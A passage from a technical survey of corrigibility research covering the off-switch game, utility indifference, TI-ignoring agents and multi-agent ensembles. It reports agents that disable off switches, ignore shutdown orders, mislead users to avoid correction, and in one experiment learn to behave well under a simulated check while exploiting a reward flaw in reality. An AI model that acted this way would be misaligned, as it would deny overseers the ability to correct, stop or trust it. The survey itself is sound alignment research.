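The compensating reward for shutdown has to match the right alternative. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey examines a naive version that gives the agent whatever it could expect once it has reached the button. If it could expect 6 from there but 10 by a route that avoids the button, raising the value of shutdown to 6 still leaves it a reason to take the other route. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls the balance nearly impossible to strike. It proposes an agent that would prefer that nobody pressed the button but has a duty not to interfere and another to comply. As the paper acknowledges, the designer then has to specify those duties precisely enough that the agent cannot find loopholes in them.

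A TI-ignoring agent needs no compensating reward for being corrected. It plans as if no correction will happen, so it never compares a future with a correction to one without. This avoids the problem of balancing the two, but the agent plans from a false forecast.

This approach is most closely related to safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced in 2016. In their setting, a supervisor interrupts the agent by temporarily replacing its policy with another, as when someone steers a robot away from a road. An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as would be best if there were no interruptions. It isn't compensated for being interrupted, and its objective ignores the interruption's effect on its future behaviour. Everitt and colleagues took the TI-ignoring design from this work, replacing the interruption with a change of reward function.

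None of these methods makes the agent maintain the controls. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that Soares and his co-authors set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button and proved that the designs they considered fail the fourth. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises the fourth requirement as the rule that any new agents the agent creates must also be corrigible.

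*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the conditions under which utility indifference works. The human must remain vigilant and keep the ability to shut down the agent and everything it has built. The agent must treat every instruction the human might give as possible, and must be able to act cautiously without losing utility. Since an indifferent agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction, it has no reason to ensure that the human stays vigilant or remains able to carry out the shutdown.

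### What the argument assumes

The claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function rests on two assumptions. One is that the reward function, like the Bayesian agent's feedback, is private to the agent, which fails if others can read it. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that inspect each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. An agent dealing with such programs might give itself a visibly cooperative reward function so that they will help it. A TI-ignoring agent would even overestimate the benefit, because it plans as if it will keep pursuing its old goal after the change.

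The other assumption is that rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on later changes to the reward function. Suppose a designer wants a docile agent and gives it one point for every correction it accepts. The agent can then earn points by misbehaving until the user corrects it, then misbehaving again.

To show that a TI-considering agent would only ever want to preserve its reward function, Everitt and colleagues must also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to change it, since it plans as if it will never observe its later reward functions.

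### Keeping the agent from learning the truth

Training normally makes an agent's predictions more accurate, but a TI-ignoring agent has to keep an inaccurate prediction of its own future behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that optimising such a hypothetical objective may further constrain the training procedure.

Suppose the agent learns to predict the future from records of earlier episodes, in which it usually stopped collecting rocks soon after meeting the expert. If it learns what tends to follow such a meeting, it will predict few rocks on any route that passes him and will begin to avoid him. It has then become a TI-considering agent, although nobody intended that. To prevent this, the designer has to train the predictive model to predict what each action does in each state, and have the planner choose all later actions using the current reward function.

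Many agents learn the value of their actions directly from experience, without an explicit model. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what such agents learn when a supervisor or an accident changes the action they were about to take. Correcting an agent's reward function has a similar effect, because its later actions are no longer the ones it would have chosen under the earlier function.

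They compared four learning algorithms. Three of them keep a table with a value for each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm adjusts the value of the action just performed, using the reward received plus an estimate of what the next state is worth. The algorithms differ in that estimate:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent will be allowed to perform it.
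- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would choose next.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurs next, including any change the supervisor makes.

The fourth is an evolution strategy. It tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that collect more total reward, without keeping such a table.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed the agent's actions, provided the agent tries every action in every state often enough. Empirical Sarsa accounts for changes to future actions but not to the present one, and it may have no stable solution in some environments. Maximising total reward, as the evolution strategy does, accounts for both, so the agent can have an incentive to avoid the supervisor and to shape its own policy so that the supervisor leaves its actions unchanged.

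The algorithms were tested in two small grid worlds adapted from work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies in the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random.

In the third test, which is original to the paper, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

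The average rewards in the last column follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Policy in the oversight test | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 |
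| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw where doing so earns the most reward. It arrived at this deceptive policy in all 100 training runs because such policies scored higher. Q-learning attempts the exploit openly, and the supervisor catches it every time. When the supervisor aborts the task, the algorithm attributes the loss to the action "abort", so the exploit keeps its high value in the table. Langlois and Everitt say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable here, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the overseer.

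Leike's group had seen a similar difference between Q-learning and Sarsa and suspected that it arose because Q-learning is off-policy (it evaluates a policy other than the one the agent is following), while Sarsa is on-policy (it evaluates the agent's own policy). The new results rule this out, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends on whether the learning rule uses the action the agent would have chosen next or the action actually taken.

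The evidence is limited because the environments are tiny and the proofs for the first three algorithms cover only versions that store a separate value for every state and action. In the off-switch test, some runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies late in training, probably because the learning rate was fixed. Langlois and Everitt also changed the agent's actions rather than its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore say only that Q-learning *may* be naturally TI-ignoring and that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering.

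Each algorithm that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because it ignored all changes to its actions, whether a supervisor made them or the agent caused them by drinking. A designer can get an agent to avoid the whisky and still leave the off switch alone by treating the whisky's effect as part of how the world responds to the agent's chosen action. But the designer then has to decide in advance which kinds of interference the agent should foresee, and this only works when the change depends on the action the agent has just chosen.

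### What indifference does not supply

In the 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues give three examples of how a TI-ignoring agent can tolerate correction and still leave the user worse off.

In the first, the user wants a million diamonds, but the current reward function rewards every diamond. The agent sets up a diamond-making process that cannot be stopped. When the user has enough diamonds and corrects the reward function, the agent accepts the correction, but the process keeps running. The agent may have made the process unstoppable without intending to thwart the user. It plans as if more diamonds will always be rewarded, so adding an off switch would take effort and bring no expected benefit. For the same reason, an agent that builds other agents has no incentive to make sure they accept correction.

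In the second example, some squares of the grid world hold the agent's reward settings, and stepping on one reverses its setting. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to seek out or avoid these squares, so it will cross one if that is the shortest way to a diamond. It may then start avoiding diamonds. A TI-considering agent would go around the square. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

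In the third example, the agent has no reason to repair a broken feedback channel. Soares and his co-authors included the repair of safety measures in their original idea of corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists it among the requirements that go beyond getting an agent to shut down on request. The same paper drops the usual requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An indifferent agent has no reason to do so.

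Everitt and colleagues reply that the reward model itself must assign low reward to states in which the user can no longer stop or correct the agent. The agent will then avoid those states for the same reason that it looks for diamonds. It will prefer a process with an off switch, and it will repair the microphone because a dead microphone lowers its reward.

For this to work, the reward model must learn that losing control is bad before the agent can cause an irreversible loss, so the user must be able to give feedback about situations that have not happened yet. The model must also recognise loss of control in unfamiliar forms, such as a subordinate program that ignores instructions or a user who has stopped paying attention. Finally, the penalty must outweigh what the agent would gain from the loss of control. If a process with an off switch would make nine million diamonds and one without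 it would make ten million, the agent will still choose the second if the penalty is worth less than a million diamonds.

The penalty must also apply to a state of the world, such as a dead microphone. If the reward model instead rewards the agent for being corrected, it breaks the assumption that rewards depend only on states, and the agent again has a reason to provoke corrections.

Indifference was appealing partly because it works with any reward function that meets the two assumptions, however badly that function describes what the user wants. Under this reply, whether the agent looks after the feedback channel depends on one part of the reward function being right from early on. That part is much smaller than everything the user wants, so it may be easier to learn. But if the reward model is wrong about that part, the user can correct the mistake only while the channel still works.

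## When preventing tampering gets in the way of correction

Tampering and correction both change the reward function the agent pursues. They differ in who starts the change and in whether it brings the function closer to what the user wants. But both may reach the agent as the same kind of message through the same channel, so an agent that discounts suspect feedback may discount a genuine correction too.

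Suppose a Bayesian agent is 95% sure that its plan is what the user wants, and it receives a message that the plan is wrong. If it considers the channel 90% reliable, its confidence falls to 68%. If it has found forged messages on that channel and now considers it only 60% reliable, its confidence falls only to 93%. The caution that protects the agent from forged messages also makes it almost disregard a real correction from the user. A TI-ignoring agent would accept the new reward function in both cases, but it would also accept a forged one.

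The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) divides the ways of getting an agent to accept shutdown or modification into indifference (such as utility indifference), ignorance (such as the TI-ignoring agent) and uncertainty. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to accept correction, because the user has information that the agent lacks. An uncertain agent could in principle accept a real correction and still reject a forged one.

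### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known formal argument for uncertainty. In the game, a robot considering an act has three options. It can act at once and bypass human oversight, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to either allow the act or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only she knows what the act is worth to her.

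Some illustrative numbers, which do not come from the paper, show how this works. Suppose the act is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A perfect human allows the act only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good acts and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

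0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

The robot therefore defers only if e is below 0.4. The limit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Robot defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |

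In each row, the robot defers only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to err by acting alone. The stakes also matter. If a bad act loses 50 instead of 1, a robot that is 99% confident still defers to someone who errs a third of the time, provided it knows the size of the loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because she lets the robot act if the act is good for her and switches it off if the act is bad. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing about the act from the shutdown, and it would do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

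A robot that is certain of an action's value learns nothing about that value from the human's choice, so it defers to her only if it expects her to choose perfectly. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would probably press a big red off switch for no good reason, so the car should not offer one.

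For cases between these extremes, the paper assumes that the robot's belief about the act's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an act worth U, and let C be the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The robot's gain from deferring, compared with its next best option, is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

The slope π′ measures how strongly her choice responds to the act's value. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and she is discerning. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. The paper assumes Boltzmann rationality, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. This assumption is more favorable to her than a fixed error rate, because her mistakes do less harm.

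In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer cannot solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

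### When the agent has learned enough

In the game, the robot can learn more about what the human wants only from her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

For example, suppose the robot is 60% confident that an act is good and the human errs 10% of the time, so deferring to her is worth 0.5. If the robot could disable the switch, read her private letters, and then judge the act correctly 95% of the time, that would be worth 0.55. The robot would calculate that this serves her better, but she could no longer stop it.

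An agent can also stop deferring without disabling anything. If the same robot first gets one favourable answer from a source that is 90% reliable, its confidence rises from 60% to 93%. Acting at once is now worth 0.86, while deferring to her is worth 0.83, so the robot no longer waits for her decision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers to the user only because it is uncertain treats her as a source of information, not as someone with authority over it. Once it has learned what it can from her, it has no reason to let her decide.

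If the agent's prior and likelihood are correct, this may do no harm, because the agent judges better than she does. But an agent with a bad likelihood can become just as confident, and then it stops deferring to her when she most needs to correct it.

### A sign error that turns objections into noise

Ryan Carey constructed cases of this kind in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. An agent chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 if a hidden parameter θ is 0, or −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows the true one.

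There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, so that the agent values the gamble at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. The agent does not consider that its code might be wrong. Since both values are more than 1, the faulty agent always gambles, whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the code is faulty and θ is 1, so the gamble loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

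An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The agent assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. Under the faulty reward function, the gamble is best for both values of θ, so the agent treats a recommendation against it as a random error and learns nothing from it. If the human convinced the agent that θ is 1, it would value the gamble even more highly, at 54.

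Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on command. The human can now recommend the safe act and order a shutdown if the agent gambles. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a route avoids the place where the human can give the order, the faulty agent takes it. A large reward for shutting down also fails, because the working agent then shuts down too and nobody gains anything.

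The proofs about deference do not cover these cases because they assume that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey argues that errors in the prior or in how the agent discounts future rewards could cause similar problems. He accepts that a shutdown button depends on some part of the system working correctly, but he wants that part to be a module small enough to verify. He also wants the agent to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if the designer gets the prior and the reward function wrong.

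An agent that can modify itself might come to dismiss objections even if it started with a sound reward function. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that simplifies its own model to score better on a narrow measure. It may discard concepts such as consent or harm because they do not improve the score. When people later object that it acted without consent, it can no longer represent what their objections have in common, so it treats each one as noise or an isolated exception. The paper does not claim to have validated this in deployed systems.

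### The case for disobedience

An agent that always obeyed would avoid these failures, but it would also carry out every mistaken order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what a human gives up by insisting on obedience. In the paper's model, a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. Each action has several features, and the human knows how much weight she gives each one. The robot tries to infer those weights from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken.

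Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. They define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects to earn compared with simply following orders. Most of their results are for a version in which one step does not affect the next:

- A robot that correctly averages over everything it believes about the human never does worse, in expectation, than one that always obeys.
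- The best robot always obeys if and only if the human always gives the best order.
- A robot whose estimate converges on the truth ends up following orders only when they are the best available.

They also ran simulations with ten actions and ten features. As the robot learned, its advantage grew and its obedience fell. With a less rational human, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to get there, because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

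From this point of view, a robot can serve its user well by refusing an order. It learns what she generally wants from all her past orders, so it can recognise one that doesn't fit. If it had to obey every order, it could never do better than she does.

The guarantee assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, and Milli and colleagues studied what happens when it does not. If the model omits a feature she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. For example, she might order a slower route that saves no fuel because she enjoys the scenery, while the robot's model includes only time and fuel. No weighting of time and fuel makes that route best, so the robot treats her order as a mistake. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot is more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys.

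Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers the human's preferences. If the designer limits how large the weights can be, a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the human's orders most probable, follows her first order whenever some set of weights would make it the best action. A robot that also takes a prior into account may refuse that order. Milli and colleagues use this difference to test for missing features. A robot using the maximum likelihood estimate should nearly always obey the first order, so if it finds that it would not, its model is probably missing features and it should defer to the human.

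Carey examines a similar safeguard from the same group, called policy mixing. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are good, it starts making its own decisions. Otherwise, it continues to obey. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot distinguish a better action from a worse one and always performs the worse one when it decides for itself. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the better action. The robot's model represents both actions as the same, so it predicts her orders perfectly. The robot therefore passes the test and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

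Carey agrees with Milli and colleagues that an agent with an accurate model should sometimes disobey, but that nobody should expect the first models to be accurate. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about Bayesian agents. Ignoring a wrong correction does no harm, but an agent with a misspecified likelihood may mistake a valid correction for a wrong one, and it cannot detect the mistake by consulting the same likelihood again.

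### When the user and the agent know different things

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human can judge the robot's proposed action at least as well as the robot can. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In this version, even an agent helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown when both play optimally.

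An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent has a software patch ready to install, which is equally likely to be A or B. The office is equally likely to be busy or quiet. The user knows whether the office is busy but not which patch is ready. The agent does not know whether the office is busy.

| Patch | Value if the office is busy | Value if the office is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −1 |
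| B | −5 | +3 |

If the agent always asks before installing, the user sees the same request for both patches. On a busy day, the two possible outcomes cancel out, and on a quiet day, installing is worth 1 on average, so this plan has an expected value of 0.5. The best plan is to install A without asking and ask only about B. The user then knows that a request means B, and the expected value rises to 1.75. On a quiet day, however, the agent installs A even though the user would have correctly refused it if she had known about it.

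In this example, a message identifying the waiting patch would restore deference. The agent could then always ask, and the expected value would be 2. But Garber and colleagues find that limited communication can also make the agent defer less, even though they prove that more communication never reduces the expected payoff that the agent and user share. A designer who chooses an interface only because it improves results may therefore leave the user with less control.

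The user's actions can also be too ambiguous to correct the agent, even when she makes almost no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling. Suppose someone who wants tea always picks up the teapot, while someone who wants any hot drink is equally likely to pick up the teapot or the coffee pot. If the agent starts out thinking both goals are equally likely and sees the user pick up the teapot, the probability it assigns to her wanting tea rises to two thirds. Making her more reliable would not raise that probability, because she might also pick up the teapot if she wanted any hot drink.

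If the agent starts out confident in the wrong goal, this kind of evidence cannot raise its belief in the right one as high. If it is 95% sure that she wants any hot drink, seeing her pick up the teapot raises its belief that she specifically wants tea from 5% to just under 10%. To correct it, she needs to do something that someone happy with any hot drink would not do, such as pouring away the coffee.

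### Objections the safe policy would never have prompted

The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, even when it fully understands that she is upset.

Suppose an agent digs for diamonds with heavy machinery and muddies a neighbour's well. The user had never thought about the well, but now she tells the agent to stop. However, the agent learns its reward function from the feedback it would have received under a safe policy, which digs slowly by hand. Under that policy the well would have stayed clean and nobody would have complained, so the reward function counts only diamonds and the agent keeps using the machinery.

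A more careful safe policy can make this worse. Suppose fast digging produces ten diamonds and muddies the well, while careful digging produces two and leaves the well clear. The user considers a muddy well as bad as losing 100 diamonds, but the reward model learns this only if the imagined feedback contains a complaint. If the safe policy muddies the well with probability s, and she always complains when it does, the agent values fast digging at 10 − 100s and prefers it to careful digging whenever s is below 8%. The agent would therefore switch from careful to fast digging if the safe policy muddied the well in one replay out of twenty instead of one out of ten.

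The user's real complaint can still inform the agent if, under the safe policy, the agent would have asked her a relevant question. If that policy involves regularly asking her what to avoid, her complaint helps the agent predict her answer. But she may think of wells only after seeing a muddy one, so she would not have mentioned them under the safe policy. A designer could choose a less cautious safe policy that would prompt more objections, but an agent following it would also be more likely to influence people or consult poor sources, which would make the imagined feedback less trustworthy.

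A Bayesian agent with a reasonable likelihood treats the same complaint as evidence that the user cares about the well, regardless of which policy prompted it. A TI-ignoring agent stops as soon as the reward model includes the well in its reward function. The counterfactual agent disregards the complaint because it excludes any feedback that its own conduct alone has produced. This rule protects the agent from the fool, but it excludes honest reactions to real damage along with forced confessions.

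### Correction from a user the agent has misled

Whether the user corrects the agent depends on what she believes is happening. If the agent's reports show how many diamonds it has found but not the state of the well, she may see no reason to object. Her silence is then only weak evidence that she would approve of what the agent is doing if she knew the state of the well.

An agent can misread a user's silence. Suppose it is 60% sure that she would accept its plan, and it assumes that she would object to a harmful plan 90% of the time. If she says nothing, its confidence rises to 94%. But if its own reports have hidden the harm, she would have said nothing either way, so her silence is no evidence of what she wants and the agent's confidence should have stayed at 60%. Under the rule from the off-switch game, with equal stakes on both sides, the agent would now defer only to a user who errs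 less than 6% of the time.

Adding the user's beliefs to the causal influence diagram shows which agents have an incentive to mislead her. The state affects her beliefs, and her beliefs affect her feedback. An ordinary agent may therefore gain reward by giving her beliefs that lead to favourable feedback. A TI-considering agent may instead mislead her to prevent a correction that would redirect its later actions.

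If the user's beliefs affect only her feedback, the Bayesian agent has a reason to keep her well informed, because an informed user gives more useful answers. In the off-switch game, if the agent is 60% confident in its plan, deferring to a user who errs 30% of the time has an expected value of 0.3. Explaining the plan well enough to reduce her error rate to 10% raises that to 0.5. But the benefit depends on what the agent counts as an error. Carey's faulty agent counts every objection to the gamble as an error, so it would see talking her out of objecting as improving her judgement.

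If the user's wants also depend on her beliefs, the Bayesian agent can gain by changing those beliefs, just as it could gain by persuading her to want rocks. For example, if she wants the mine to expand only because she thinks it is harmless, the agent might hide the damage from her.

The counterfactual agent gains nothing by misleading the user into giving favourable feedback. But a misled user's answers, like the impatient expert's, are poor evidence of the feedback she would have given under the safe policy.

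The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence her feedback by deceiving her, but it also has no reason to correct a misunderstanding that it or someone else has caused. It will accept her next correction even if she bases it on a false report.

The user's beliefs also affect what she does in the world, which can give any of these agents an incentive to mislead her. If she thinks the mine is going well, she may buy the agent more machines, which produce more diamonds. The agent's action affects her beliefs, which affect the state of the world and therefore the reward, without involving her feedback. None of the three remedies prevents this, because they change only how feedback influences the reward function.

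### Tolerance, maintenance and temperance

In the 2019 version, Everitt and colleagues rate the Bayesian and counterfactual agents above the TI-ignoring one on maintenance and temperance. Both agents want more feedback, so they have reason to protect the user's ability to give it. They also foresee that later feedback may change their goals, so they have reason to avoid irreversible acts. A TI-ignoring agent has neither reason, as in the example of the diamond-making process that nobody could stop.

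Everitt and colleagues strongly qualify this ranking. A Bayesian agent with a misspecified likelihood may become overconfident and lose these advantages, and if nobody can correct the likelihood, it may not even be weakly corrigible. They link the counterfactual agent's tolerance to whether real, untampered feedback changes its objective. By that standard, an agent that disregards a correction falls short even if it did nothing to prevent the correction. The table applies this standard to all three remedies.

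| Remedy | Tolerance: the agent does not prevent a correction, and the correction takes effect | Maintenance: it keeps the correction channel working | Temperance: it avoids acts that are hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoning | Yes, if its prior and likelihood are sound and it still expects to learn from the user's decision | Yes, until it has little left to learn from the user or finds a better source | Yes, if it considers it possible that later feedback will change its mind |
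| Counterfactual reasoning | Yes, if the user would also have made the correction under the safe policy and the agent's causal model is sound | Yes, as long as real feedback helps it predict the imagined feedback | Yes, if it expects that prediction to change |
| Corrigibility (TI-ignoring agent) | Yes, if the reward function is private to the agent and depends only on states of the world | Only if the reward function already gives low reward for a broken channel | Only if the reward function already gives low reward for states the user can no longer change |

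## Designs that combine the remedies

The Bayesian and counterfactual agents plan for future feedback but may misread a correction. A TI-ignoring agent accepts every correction but does not prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent infers what the user wants but is indifferent to changes in how it makes that inference.

### Indifference to the learning process

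The Bayesian agent's likelihood determines what it concludes from each piece of feedback, and the counterfactual agent's causal model has a similar role. According to the 2019 version, both agents judge their plans by their current learning process, so neither gains by switching to one that would return an easier reward function. But if such an agent foresees that the user will change its learning process, it has the same reason to prevent the change as a TI-considering agent has to avoid the expert. Its later self would act on conclusions that its present likelihood doesn't support.

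The compromise applies the TI-ignoring design only to the learning process. The agent still plans for the feedback it expects, but it plans as if it will interpret all of that feedback with its current likelihood or causal model.

In the earlier example, the Bayesian agent's likelihood treats the fool as 90% reliable, although its predictive model correctly forecasts that he will always say "rock". The expert has said "diamond", ten actions remain, and the agent values two visits to the fool followed by eight rocks at 7.2. Suppose the user is watching the fool's front door and will correct the likelihood after the first visit, but the agent can use the back door, which takes one extra action. These numbers are illustrative.

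If the agent foresees the correction, it expects to be seeking diamonds after one visit through the front door. Under its current likelihood, the user would then be equally likely to want rocks, so nine attempts at a diamond would be worth only 1.125. The back door leaves time for seven rocks, worth 6.3, so the agent uses the back door. The indifferent agent ignores the correction and uses the front door. The user then corrects the likelihood, the agent's belief in diamonds returns to 0.9, and its nine remaining attempts bring her 2.25 diamonds on average.

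This works only if the agent has kept a record of the feedback as well as its conclusions. If it had stored only its belief after the first visit, which was even odds, it would have no feedback to reinterpret using the new likelihood, and it would still prefer nine rocks to nine attempts at a diamond.

Representing this in a causal influence diagram takes some extra work, because the diagrams assume that all agents share the same probabilities, and an agent with a new likelihood does not share them with its earlier self. The 2019 version suggests using John Harsanyi's 1967 method, which represents players with different beliefs as players with the same beliefs but different information.

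### The override

The user may realise that the likelihood is wrong without knowing how to fix it. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues propose that she then replace the whole learning process with one that always returns the current reward function. The agent has no reason to resist, since its plans never took the replacement into account. From then on it is an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, and she can correct its reward function directly.

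The override also helps when a counterfactual agent ignores a complaint about a muddied well because nobody would have complained under the safe policy. The user can install a reward function that takes the well into account, so what she would have said under the safe policy no longer matters.

She has to check which reward function she is freezing. After one visit to the fool, the misled Bayesian agent gives rocks and diamonds equal weight, and rocks are easier to get. If she freezes that estimate, the agent will collect rocks until she edits the function. The override also removes the agent's foresight, so it stops asking questions and no longer avoids irreversible acts in case she objects later.

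Until the user uses the override, the agent has the same reasons to seek feedback and act cautiously as the Bayesian or counterfactual agent, and, like the TI-ignoring agent, it tolerates changes to its learning process. But it has no reason to protect the override. Suppose the user gives feedback through a microphone and changes the learning process at a separate terminal. If the microphone breaks, the agent will repair it because it learns from it, but it might take the spare part from the terminal because it plans as if nobody will ever use the terminal.

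The designer also has to decide in advance which messages count as feedback and which change the learning process. If the user says into the microphone that the fool is unreliable, the agent uses the faulty likelihood to interpret that message too. Entering the same words at the terminal would change the likelihood.

### Three agents and a vote

The 2019 version also suggests, in a single sentence, that the best solution may be to run all three agents together and let them vote on or veto each other's plans. It does not explain how the voting would work, but the earlier examples give some idea of what such an ensemble would catch.

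How well the agents protect against harmful plans depends much on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each one wrongly approves a harmful plan 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority approves the plan 2.8% of the time, and all three approve it 0.1% of the time. If half of each agent's mistakes come from a cause that affects all three, a majority approves it 5.8% of the time and all three approve it 5.0% of the time, so giving each agent a veto fails about fifty times as often as it would with independent mistakes.

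| Source of the error | Agents it misleads | Does a majority vote stop the bad plan? | Does a single veto stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likelihood treats the fool as reliable | Bayesian | Yes | Yes |
| The safe policy often consults the fool | Counterfactual | Yes | Yes |
| The fool speaks to the agent as it passes | TI-ignoring | Yes | Yes |
| The safe policy would not have prompted the user's complaint, and the likelihood treats it as noise | Bayesian and counterfactual | No | Yes |
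| The expert is wrong about what the user wants | All three | No | No |
| The world model omits the link between digging and the well | All three | No | No |

The first three errors each come from a part that only one agent has. The last two come from things the agents are likely to share, since a designer would probably give all three the same world model and trusted sources. The agents may also share a list of possible reward functions that omits something the user cares about. Separately trained world models would help, unless their training data all had the same gap.

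The fourth error shows that a majority vote can block a correction. The TI-ignoring agent accepts the user's complaint and votes to stop digging, but the other two outvote it. A veto would let it stop the other two.

Vetoes can also block good plans. If each of the three agents independently vetoes a good plan 10% of the time, about 27% of good plans fail. The TI-ignoring agent sees no benefit in asking questions, so if it vetoed every plan except its favourite, the ensemble would stop asking the expert anything. Under a looser rule, an agent could veto only plans it considers no better than doing nothing. This would still stop the trip to the fool for a rock. But if the fool has already persuaded the TI-ignoring agent that the user wants rocks, that agent vetoes diamonds, the others veto rocks, and the ensemble does nothing, which may be acceptable in a mine but not in a car on a motorway.

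Combining the agents can also give them a new reason to tamper. Francis Rhys Ward's *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes how agents that learn from humans may have incentives to manipulate each other's reward functions to change each other's behaviour. In the ensemble, for example, a Bayesian agent that mistakenly wants rocks might favour a route past the fool because his answer would persuade the TI-ignoring agent to vote for rocks too. The feedback would then affect the world through another agent's vote, so it would no longer be private to the agent that interprets it.

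One possible repair is to extend indifference to the whole group. *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents* presents a formalism, developed with Henrik Åslund, in which each agent is indifferent to changes in its own reward function and in the other agents' reward functions. Like utility indifference, it relies on compensating rewards, which the TI-ignoring design avoids.

### Rewriting a goal so that it accepts updates

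Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* rewrites almost any goal so that the agent loses nothing by accepting an update. In Hudson's example, an agent in a grid world heads for a target. The direct path crosses a tile that may send a shutdown request, and a button off the path disables the tile.

Hudson first gives the agent an extra choice with every action, which is whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives while it acts. Refusing is free. The agent then has no reason to pay for any other way of avoiding updates, such as a detour to the button. The second step is to reward each action as if the agent had refused updates, even if it accepts them, and to add a small bonus for accepting:

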